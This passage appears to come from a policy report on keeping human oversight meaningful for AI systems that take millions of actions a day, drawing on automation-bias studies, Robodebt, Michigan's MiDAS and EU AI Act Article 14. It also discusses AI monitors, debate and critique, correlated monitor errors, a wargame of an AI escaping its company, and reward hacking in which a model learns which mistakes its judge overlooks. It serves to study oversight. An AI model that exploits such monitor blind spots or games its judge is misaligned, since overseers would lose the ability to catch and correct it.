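| 100,000 | 1,040 | 10% | 0.1 of 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,400 | 63% | 1 of 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 31,250 | 95% | 3 of 10 |

With ten harmful actions a day, 1,040 reviewers would see none of them on nine days in ten. A staff of 31,250 would almost certainly see at least one each day, but would still miss about seven.

Small samples work better against a fault that recurs. At 100,000 checks a day, the smaller team completes three million in a month, by which time it has probably seen the fault. The system will have taken about 300 harmful actions in the meantime. That may be tolerable if the harm is a late payment, but not if it is a power cut to a hospital.

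### When the work grows faster than the staff

Software companies already face this problem, because AI can write code faster than people can check it. Normally, a colleague reviews each change a developer proposes to a shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that told its staff to double their output with AI. The company kept pace by letting more changes bypass human reviewers rather than by making those reviewers faster. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People who still reviewed AI-written changes seem to have taken care, leaving about 9 per cent more comments on them than on other changes.

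*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, but less than 30 per cent of those from "fleet operators", the contributors whose work showed the strongest signs of automation. The rate for fleet operators was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so automation can't explain the whole gap.

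It isn't clear that AI reviewers reduce the workload of human reviewers. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI review improved quality and speed, yet those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This may be because the busiest teams were the most likely to adopt it. One company, StrongDM, has abandoned human review and instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code they write.

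### Stopping an action in time

Finding a harmful action is useful for prevention only if

detection time + decision time + intervention time < time until the harm

Suppose the water company's agent runs a pump so fast that the tank will overflow in two hours. An alarm reaches the control room after 30 minutes, the employee on duty takes 20 minutes to decide what to do, and a technician needs 40 minutes to get to the pump and turn it off, which leaves half an hour to spare. If the employee first has to spend 45 minutes trying to reach a sleeping manager, the tank overflows even though the alarm worked. If the agent sends a medical file to the wrong address, the harm is done within a second.

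In June 2026, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues studied this problem for AI coding agents that work inside the company that develops them (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*). They used three safety engineering methods, including the one that Barrett and colleagues had applied to AI. They identified eight hazards, which are just as relevant to a benefits office.

| Hazard | What it could look like in a benefits office |
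|---|---|
| The AI has more permissions than its task requires | An assistant that only needs to read claims can also stop payments |
| People use its output without effective independent checks | Caseworkers approve refusals after reading only the assistant's summary |
| Automated filters alone decide what monitoring data people see | Software discards the one important alert as a duplicate |
| Safeguards don't match the model's real abilities or autonomy | The office installs a more capable model and keeps the old limits |
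| The task goes beyond what anyone has validated | An assistant tested on housing claims starts deciding disability claims |
| The AI acts faster than people can detect a problem and intervene | It refuses thousands of claims before anyone reads the first alert |
| The AI influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it | Its past decisions become the standard for checking new ones |
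| Dependencies prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier state | The office has no other way to pay people |

Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic company from public documents rather than observing a real one, so their list covers things that could go wrong in such a company but doesn't measure how often they happen.

Where companies publish a figure, a human reviewer sees a suspicious case about 30 minutes after the agent's session ends. A system that takes ten million actions a day would take about 208,000 more in that time. Some agents work for hours or even a day, so if one does something harmful in the first minute of an eight-hour session, a reviewer may not see it for eight and a half hours. These delays also assume that the monitoring software flags the case. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until six days after the Hugging Face break-in had ended. Verma (2026),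 in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

Carlucci and colleagues propose that when an agent works faster than its reviewers can check, it should be slowed down or its outputs held until they catch up. Somebody needs the authority to do that. In the published safety frameworks and laws the researchers studied, a senior safety officer may widen a model's use inside the company before a full audit is complete. The documents also mention a power to pause or restrict the model, but don't specify who holds it. Companies may well have settled this privately. If they haven't, an employee who spots a fault overnight must first find out whose permission is needed, which delays the decision.

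Oversight can also weaken without anyone breaking a rule. Carlucci and colleagues describe how staff might grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything and leave review requirements unchanged while the workload grows. Each step may be sensible, but they all respond to the same pressure for speed, so several safeguards can weaken at once and a fault that gets past one may get past the rest.

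### Paying attention

Even a reviewer with enough time may approve a harmful action because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The reviewer may follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

Reviewers find it especially hard to stay attentive when faults are rare. A reviewer who checks 96 random actions a day, 220 days a year, would see a one-in-a-million harmful action about once in 47 years. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Airports counter this by inserting images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures. An operator could similarly add known bad actions to a reviewer's queue.

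In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how well people catch different kinds of error. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted mistakes in them. Participants caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of mistakes that required understanding the rules for what counted. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants did not help, though the bonus was small. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

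If reviewers recognise a harmful action with probability d, the chance that they find at least one becomes 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ. If d is 31 per cent, they would need about 9.7 million checks a day, instead of three million, for a 95 per cent chance. Those checks would cover almost everything the system does. Errors in the decisions that matter most here, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, are probably more like the rule-based errors than the swapped digits.

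Training professionals to use AI critically doesn't reliably stop them from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose recommendations contained no planted errors scored 84.9 per cent for their reasoning, while those given deliberately wrong advice on three of the six patients scored 73.3 per cent.

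Wrong suggestions can mislead experienced specialists too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The suggestions were simulated and 12 of the 40 test cases had a wrong one, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

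Other studies found a much weaker effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. In the trials where AI advice could mislead or help them, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of these trials. Reviewers who dismiss correct warnings that often would also be a weak safeguard.

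Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. After seeing the AI's estimate, they dropped a correct judgement in 38 of 560 cases, or 7 per cent, and corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make them drop correct judgements more often, but it seems to have made the errors larger. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence for automation bias was generally weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies with strong effects used paid online workers who had little reason to be careful.

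When people saw the AI's answer may explain part of the difference. The cadets and pathologists gave their own answer first, whereas Beck and colleagues' participants started from the AI's suggestion. Carlucci and colleagues warn of the same danger in code review, because a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation along with its code may only check whether the two agree. Asking reviewers to decide first is therefore promising, but it saves no time because they must do the whole job themselves.

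Accuracy cues can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested them in a trial with 72 doctors. Doctors who saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. However, three other language models produced the ratings, so the doctors' review still depended partly on AI.

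### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that people can have full authority over an automated system and still fail to correct it for years. From 2015, software compared the income that benefit claimants had reported to the welfare agency with the annual income in their tax records. If the two differed and the claimant did not explain why, the software spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights.

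Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The software would have spread her earnings evenly over the year, counting A$1,000 even in the fortnights when she had truthfully reported earning nothing. It would then have calculated a debt for benefits she was entitled to.

Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 such discrepancies a year and could ask employers for pay records. By late 2016 the agency was sending up to 20,000 letters a week, and claimants had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes from years earlier. Officials conceded in 2017 that about one in five people who received a first letter owed nothing. That figure understates the problem, because it leaves out people who couldn't produce their payslips and were charged anyway. A court later put the unlawful demands at A$1.76 billion.

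A larger team of reviewers would not necessarily have helped, because most of the debts followed the scheme's rule and the rule was unlawful. The people in charge had known enough to stop the scheme for about five years before they did. Government lawyers doubted its legality in 2014, before it began, and in 2017 a tribunal member ruled that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, but it kept using the method until November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in court.

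### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software called MiDAS, which looked for fraud by comparing claims with employers' records. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked. It then sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not reply within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds.

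The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Of the 40,195 findings the software made alone, 85 per cent were wrong. Staff were involved in the other 22,589, and 44 per cent of those were wrong.

Human involvement may have halved the error rate, though the two groups of cases probably differed in other ways. Even so, almost half of the fraud findings that involved an employee were wrong. The agency stopped issuing fraud findings without human review in 2015, after claimants sued. It did not finish its own review until 2017, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit. By then some claimants had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

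### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known attempt to make human oversight a legal duty. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those that decide on public benefits or serve as safety components in water and electricity supply. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

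- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can exempt police and border authorities. This much checking is feasible because it applies only to alerts. In the earlier example of a million faces and 109 alerts, two five-minute checks per alert would take about 18 hours of work a day. If each person independently missed 30 per cent of false matches, both would miss only 9 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because a close lookalike is likely to fool both.

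These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to most stand-alone uses, such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. Systems used only for national security or defence are exempt. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring also excludes financial fraud detection, so Article 14 may not apply to a model that blocks cards.

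Article 14 covers most of the abilities reviewers need, but it doesn't limit how many actions one person may supervise or specify how quickly that person must be able to stop the system. An office with one well-trained reviewer and ten million actions a day might try to argue that it complied. A court could reject that argument because the Act requires measures to be proportionate to the risk, but probably only after something had gone wrong. The duty to remain aware of automation bias also looks weak, given how the doctors in Pakistan performed after 20 hours of training.

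### Where human review still works

Defenders of human oversight may fairly reply that reviewers can concentrate on dangerous actions instead of checking at random. There is also good evidence that expert review improves an AI's work. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5 per cent of a medical model's answers. When cardiologists supervised the model, they caught most of these statements, and together they made fewer errors overall.

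Suppose fixed rules select the 20,000 most serious of the system's daily actions, such as ending a benefit or cutting off a household's power, and that these include nine of the day's ten harmful actions. The same 1,040 reviewers could spend 25 minutes checking each one. They would see nine harmful actions a day instead of one every ten days. If they recognised only 31 per cent of them, they would still stop almost three a day.

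This depends on the rules correctly identifying which actions are serious. An action's type is hard to disguise, since a power cut is recognizable whatever reason the system gives for it. But harm can also come from many small actions that may each stay below the threshold, such as five small increases in a pump's speed that add up to a large one. The rules would also have to count totals per person, pump or street.

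Making actions reversible gives reviewers more time. A bank can freeze a card rather than cancel it, and a benefits office can keep paying while it investigates. Reversibility protects people least when an action causes further harm before anyone reverses it. A tenant who misses a rent payment because of a frozen card may get an eviction notice before the bank unfreezes the card.

A compulsory delay also gives people more time to intervene. If a disconnection takes effect only 48 hours after the household receives a warning, a 30-minute monitoring delay hardly matters. Delays don't suit emergencies, such as a fraudulent payment in progress or a power line about to overheat. They also create queues. If reviewers can handle 20,000 held actions a day and 22,000 arrive, 60,000 will be waiting after a month, and managers will be tempted to approve them in bulk. The delay remains a safeguard only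 if the system has to stop taking such actions when the queue is full.

Complaints scale best, because the person affected often knows at once that something is wrong. If three in ten people harmed by the system complain, officials will hear about three of the ten harmful actions each day, 30 times as many as a random 1 per cent sample would contain. If one in 10,000 harmless actions also led to a complaint, officials would receive another 1,000 complaints a day, and 125 reviewers could spend an hour on each.

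People can't complain about a decision they never hear of, such as one to put them on a secret watchlist, and some will be too frightened or ill to try. In Michigan, many learned they had been accused only when the state took their tax refunds. Robodebt's victims complained early and loudly, but to the department that ran the scheme. Complaints therefore work as a control only if an independent body can read them, look for patterns and order the system shut down.

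Human oversight could remain meaningful even at ten million actions a day if reviewers prioritize actions by risk, there are delays that give them time to act, and people can complain through an independent route. This assumes that the dangerous actions are few and slow enough to review. These measures cannot protect people from instant, irreversible actions, such as sending out a million medical files, so humans can control those only by deciding beforehand whether to let the system take them at all.

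## Whether AI can do the overseeing

Human reviewers struggle with a system that takes ten million consequential actions a day because people are slow and expensive. If AI lowers the cost of acting, it should also lower the cost of checking. At one US cent a check, a second AI system could examine all ten million actions for $100,000 a day. Human reviewers spending five minutes on each action would need a staff of about 104,000. Suppose ten of the day's actions are harmful, and the AI monitor catches nine of them but wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. It would send people about 10,000 alerts a day, which some 104 reviewers could check at five minutes each. Ten times as many reviewers, checking actions at random, would see an average of one harmful action every ten days.

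Checking is also often easier than doing. Drawing up a timetable for 400 employees may take days, but a program can confirm in a moment that nobody has to be in two places at once. Checking that a pumping plan keeps every tank below its limit is also much easier than devising the plan. The advantage shrinks when there is no such test. To decide whether Katherine Byrne looks like a fraudster, a monitor has to weigh much the same evidence as the system that blocked her card.

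Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that use AI to help people supervise AI systems they could not supervise on their own. The main forms are AI critique, debate before a judge, splitting a task into parts people can check, and a chain in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

### Critique

In critique, one model does the work and another looks for mistakes in it. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the work and the criticism and decides whether to accept the work. Suppose the system wants to end a household's benefit because of an undeclared wage. If the critic points out that the money came from an insurance company, the judge only has to look up one payment to check.

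In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model answered 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles and argued for its answers, and a weaker model judged whether they were right. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

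The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an operator could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

Developers also use AI judges to train models, and a model rewarded for satisfying a judge can learn which mistakes the judge overlooks. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic that earned rewards by persuading the judge that answers were wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and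 held up through much more training. The gain is small, but the stability is valuable because most real tasks have no answer key to show when training has started to make the model worse.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they note that the limit may cut useful explanation.

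### Debate before a human judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and each tries to expose flaws in the other's case. A judge who knows less than either system picks the winner. The method works only if a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. For example, if one debater claims that Byrne's payments fit a fraud pattern, the other can point to the invoices that explain them.

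A single AI adviser offers no such protection. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers assigned advisers an answer to defend, right or wrong. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy fell from 62.8 to 58.7 per cent when a single adviser argued against their initial view. Overall, they were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser.

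*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after the debate. With a single adviser instead, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Weighted votes among several judges gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

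These are real gains, but a judge who is right 57.6 per cent of the time is a weak safeguard when guessing between two statements would be right 50 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues also argue that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant. When similar judges discussed a case together, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs, which is a reason to have judges vote separately.

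Debate helped AI judges much less than it helped human judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, and most other settings showed no comparable gain. A system that takes millions of actions a day would need AI judges for nearly all of them, so the better results with people apply only to the few cases that people have time to judge.

### Splitting a task into parts

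Few people could say at a glance whether it is safe to cut the power to a district for repairs. An AI system could split the question into smaller ones: whether any home relies on medical equipment, whether a backup line can carry the load, and whether the repair will finish before dark. People check each answer, and the system splits any question that is still too hard to check. This method depends on a complete list of questions. If nobody asks whether the district's water pump uses the same line, every answer could be right and the power cut could still be unsafe.

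Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried having the model fill in the parts it is confident about and leave the rest to a person. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. They also tried having the model offer people up to three possible answers with reasons.

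| Help given to groups of three people | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the assisting model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three suggested answers | 61.7%, against 62.5% without help | 20.6%, against 36.7% without help |
| The task split into parts | 64.5%, against 62.5% without help | 21.8%, against 36.2% without help |

The help hardly changed overall accuracy, but with it people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes, and correcting mistakes is the main reason to involve people. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't prove the help caused the drop. The experiment is also a poor test of splitting tasks, because the model often left people little to do. On one set of questions, it filled in 96 per cent of the parts itself.

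*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found that AI help worked better when it gave people evidence without a verdict. People and an AI fact-checker each checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by AI. The AI judged about 87.7 per cent of them correctly, compared with 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of people. When people judged only the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, and the AI judged the rest, the combined accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent. It reached 91.3 per cent when those people also saw the AI's search results and quotations but not its verdict. Showing them its verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. The search results stopped helping once people had gained practice.

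Other attempts to combine human and AI judgement have gained less. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 points over AI alone. In Shi and colleagues' data, always choosing correctly between the people's answer and the model's would have raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.0 per cent. They tested 260 ways of setting up that choice. Even with the best rule for each, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the people alone or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

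### A chain of overseers

If people can't supervise a very capable system directly, they might supervise a weaker one that they understand, use it to supervise a somewhat stronger one, and repeat this until they reach the very capable system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often this would work.

They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They rated each model separately in both roles with Elo scores, the system chess players use:

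chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

Here O is the overseer's rating in the game and S is the rating of the system it supervises. Equal ratings give the overseer an even chance of winning, and a 400-point disadvantage gives it one chance in eleven. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. They measured how skill in each game changed with general ability. They expected skill to stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise, and then level off when extra intelligence no longer helped, as in noughts and crosses.

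The table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the supervised system is 400 points stronger in general ability and the chain has the best number of steps.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden function in a program | 10.0% |
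| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The Debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating a judge, whereas in Backdoor Code greater capability helped opponents more than overseers.

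A chain of overseers, each supervising a stronger model, helps when the task favours the overseer. Suppose a system is 1,000 points stronger than its overseer in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game, and the task gives an overseer an 800-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. A single overseer is then 200 points behind and wins 24 per cent of the time. With one model in between, each overseer faces an opponent only 500 points more capable, so it is 300 points ahead and wins 85 per cent of the time. Both overseers must win for the chain to work, and they do so 72 per cent of the time. Five steps raise this to 86 per cent, but beyond six the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

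Without that advantage, extra steps make oversight less likely to succeed. If the task favours neither side and the gap is 400 points, a single overseer succeeds 9 per cent of the time and a chain of two 6 per cent. Engels and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure how performance in both roles improves with ability before choosing a chain, and to look for tasks that favour the overseer. They also point out that the risk recurs with each new generation of systems, so the chance of at least one failure keeps growing.

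The percentages are rough estimates for simple games, not for real AI systems. The researchers told models to play the opponent, and acting out an escape is very different from actually escaping. They also treated the steps as independent, although an error that one overseer misses could mislead the next.

Training experiments are more encouraging, at least for ordinary language tasks. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, exceeding the smaller models' average of 79.2 per cent. The gains were greatest when the two models had different weaknesses.

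### Monitors that miss the same things

An operator might install three monitors and hold an action if any of them flags it. If each monitor independently misses 10 per cent of harmful actions, all three miss only 0.1 per cent of these actions. With ten harmful actions a day, about one would go undetected every three months. If the monitors are identical, they all miss the same 10 per cent, and about one action would go undetected every day.

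Real models are somewhere in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

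independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges (k) and an average correlation (φ) of 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is about 2.2. Adding more similar judges would never raise it above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

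If the three monitors' misses were correlated to the same degree, about 2.7 per cent of harmful actions would get past all three, according to a common statistical model of such errors. That is much lower than the 10 per cent that one monitor would miss, but 27 times the 0.1 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

Other studies have also found that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 per cent on the second. The rates expected by chance were 33 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more errors, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026),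 the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

An AI monitor can also make the same errors as the system it supervises. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would also have given. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model above a larger, more accurate Llama model.

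Buying monitors from different suppliers seems to reduce shared errors only a little. In Kohli's test, errors had an average correlation of 0.39 between model families and about 0.44 within them, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the style of instructions or the random start of training did not remove the shared errors. Using several suppliers still helps protect against a bad update or a compromised company, but it protects much less against a misunderstanding that most models have picked up from similar training.

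All these figures come from questions with known answers, so monitors that look for harmful actions may share more or fewer errors than these figures suggest. An operator can measure this by giving every monitor the same set of known harmful actions and counting how many they all miss. Holding an action when any monitor flags it can catch harmful actions that a majority vote would miss, but it also produces more false alarms. If each of three monitors raised 10,000 false alarms a day, reviewers could face up to 30,000.

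### A second system with the same data

To judge whether the system was right to block Byrne's card, a monitor has to read her payments, the records the system linked to her and perhaps the caseworker's notes. A monitor that checks every kind of action therefore needs nearly all the data the system has. Thieves could then steal the data from either system, and a dishonest owner could misuse either one. The monitor could also infer the same unrecorded facts about people, so somebody would have to audit it as well, and an AI auditor would need the data too.

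The chain of overseers doesn't have to go on forever, because a monitor needs far less power than the system it watches. If it can only raise alerts, its mistakes waste reviewers' time but don't cut off anyone's electricity. But an alert comes too late to stop an action that does harm within a second. If the operator lets the monitor pause actions, its 10,000 false alarms a day become 10,000 wrongly delayed payments, repairs and benefits. The monitor is then helping to run the infrastructure and needs as much oversight as any other part of it.

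Narrow monitors reduce the amount of data held in one place. One monitor might see only card blocks and payment histories, and another only pump commands and tank levels. But they would miss harm that comes from combining sources, such as looking up who owns a car and then turning the traffic lights red in front of it. With 20 sources, covering every pair would take 190 monitors and covering every group of three would take 1,140, so an operator would have to choose the most dangerous combinations to monitor.

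There is little evidence that narrow AI monitors work well. Kohli mentions specialist training as one possible way to make judges more independent but calls this an open question. Elasky and colleagues' results also suggest that a critic with no more knowledge than the judge may add nothing. The best-tested narrow monitors are simple devices and fixed rules, such as a float switch or the separate safety limits on Google's cooling system. They don't read documents, so they can't share a language model's misunderstanding of one, but they also can't assess whether Byrne deserved to lose her card.

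### When the filter fails

Suppose the system takes ten harmful actions a day, and reviewers see only the actions that the monitor flags. If the monitor catches nine of the ten before an update but only one afterward, confirmed cases fall from nine a day to one. To the reviewers, this looks the same as the system becoming safer.

A monitor that passes on the cases it is unsure about will still let some errors through, because it can be confident and wrong. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that their fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences it was confident enough to settle alone, so nobody would have seen them. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all failed six of 46 hard science questions, and they were mostly confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is small, but *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tested a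 judge that escalates when unsure, also concludes that confident errors are a reason not to let any automated judge settle consequential decisions alone.

People can check the monitor by examining a random sample of the actions it did not flag, but this would be slow to reveal this fault. If the weakened monitor misses nine harmful actions a day among ten million, 1,040 reviewers who examine 100,000 unflagged actions a day will find one about every 11 days. Planting cases is much faster. The operator could feed the monitor 100 invented harmful actions a day, without carrying them out, and a drop from 90 caught to ten would be obvious the same day. But planted cases test only for the kinds of harm that somebody has thought of, so random checks and complaints are still needed to find the rest.

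Fairly good evidence supports including people in these checks, because they make different mistakes from the AI. In Shi and colleagues' study, people's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's, compared with 0.60 between the two models. On 12.7 per cent of all questions, groups of three people working without help were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong. Kohli estimates that panels of people contain about twice as many independent votes as panels of models.

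Like other reviewers, spot checkers should judge each action before they see the AI's verdict. They also need a supply of actions that the monitor hasn't filtered, because otherwise their sample will depend on the monitor they are meant to test.

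## Ways to limit what a system may combine and control

A city can make its AI system easier to oversee by limiting what the system can access. For example, if the system cannot open camera footage, nobody has to check how it uses that footage.

Suppose the city assistant that first searched records and then set the traffic signals can now also read street camera feeds and the files of 30,000 benefit claimants, and can suspend their payments. It does all of this through one account. Engineers could limit the data it can read and the actions it can take, though each limit would have drawbacks for the city.

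### Limiting access to data

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT set out the rule of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its task requires. To apply it, an engineer starts the program with no access and adds what the task needs. An AI assistant for caseworkers might get a key that opens only the claim a caseworker is handling, expires that evening and works for at most 60 claims a day. At that limit, a thief who stole the caseworker's login would need 500 days to copy 30,000 claim files.

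Least privilege requires somebody to work out what access each task needs, and staff have to wait when that person gets it wrong. The rule is also harder to apply to a general-purpose agent than to older software, because an instruction like "help the traffic department" doesn't specify the minimum access needed. Stix and colleagues advise operators to weigh the benefits of wider permissions against the loss of human oversight. Permissions that lapse unless a manager renews them would also help, since people seldom remember to remove old ones. But least privilege can't stop a caseworker from misusing a file she is entitled to open.

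Keeping data in separate stores with separate keys limits what any one account can reach. Estonia's public bodies keep their own databases and query one another through a shared exchange called X-Road, which encrypts and logs the messages. Residents can look up many of the queries about themselves. In the city, the police would hold the key to the footage and the benefits office the key to the claims, so a stolen traffic login would open neither. Separation slows work and leaves more records mismatched, for example when a claimant reports her new address to only one office. It fails if one administrator holds every key, or if an agent has an account with each office and combines the answers.

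Deleting records after a set period limits how far back anyone can search. In the earlier example, a network stored ten million face sightings a day for 180 days, and a search for one suspect would return about 18 false matches. If the network kept sightings for only a week, it would hold 70 million, and a search would return fewer than one false match on average. London's police immediately delete the face templates of passers-by who don't match their watchlist. The drawback of early deletion is that police cannot trace a suspect they identify a month later, and a woman they wrongly accuse cannot use the footage to prove where she was.

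Separate keys make deletion easier. If the city encrypts each month's footage with a different key, destroying one key makes every encrypted copy of that month's footage unreadable, including forgotten backups. Copies that somebody has already decrypted, like the Medicaid files ICE had to search for, remain readable.

### Asking questions without copying the data

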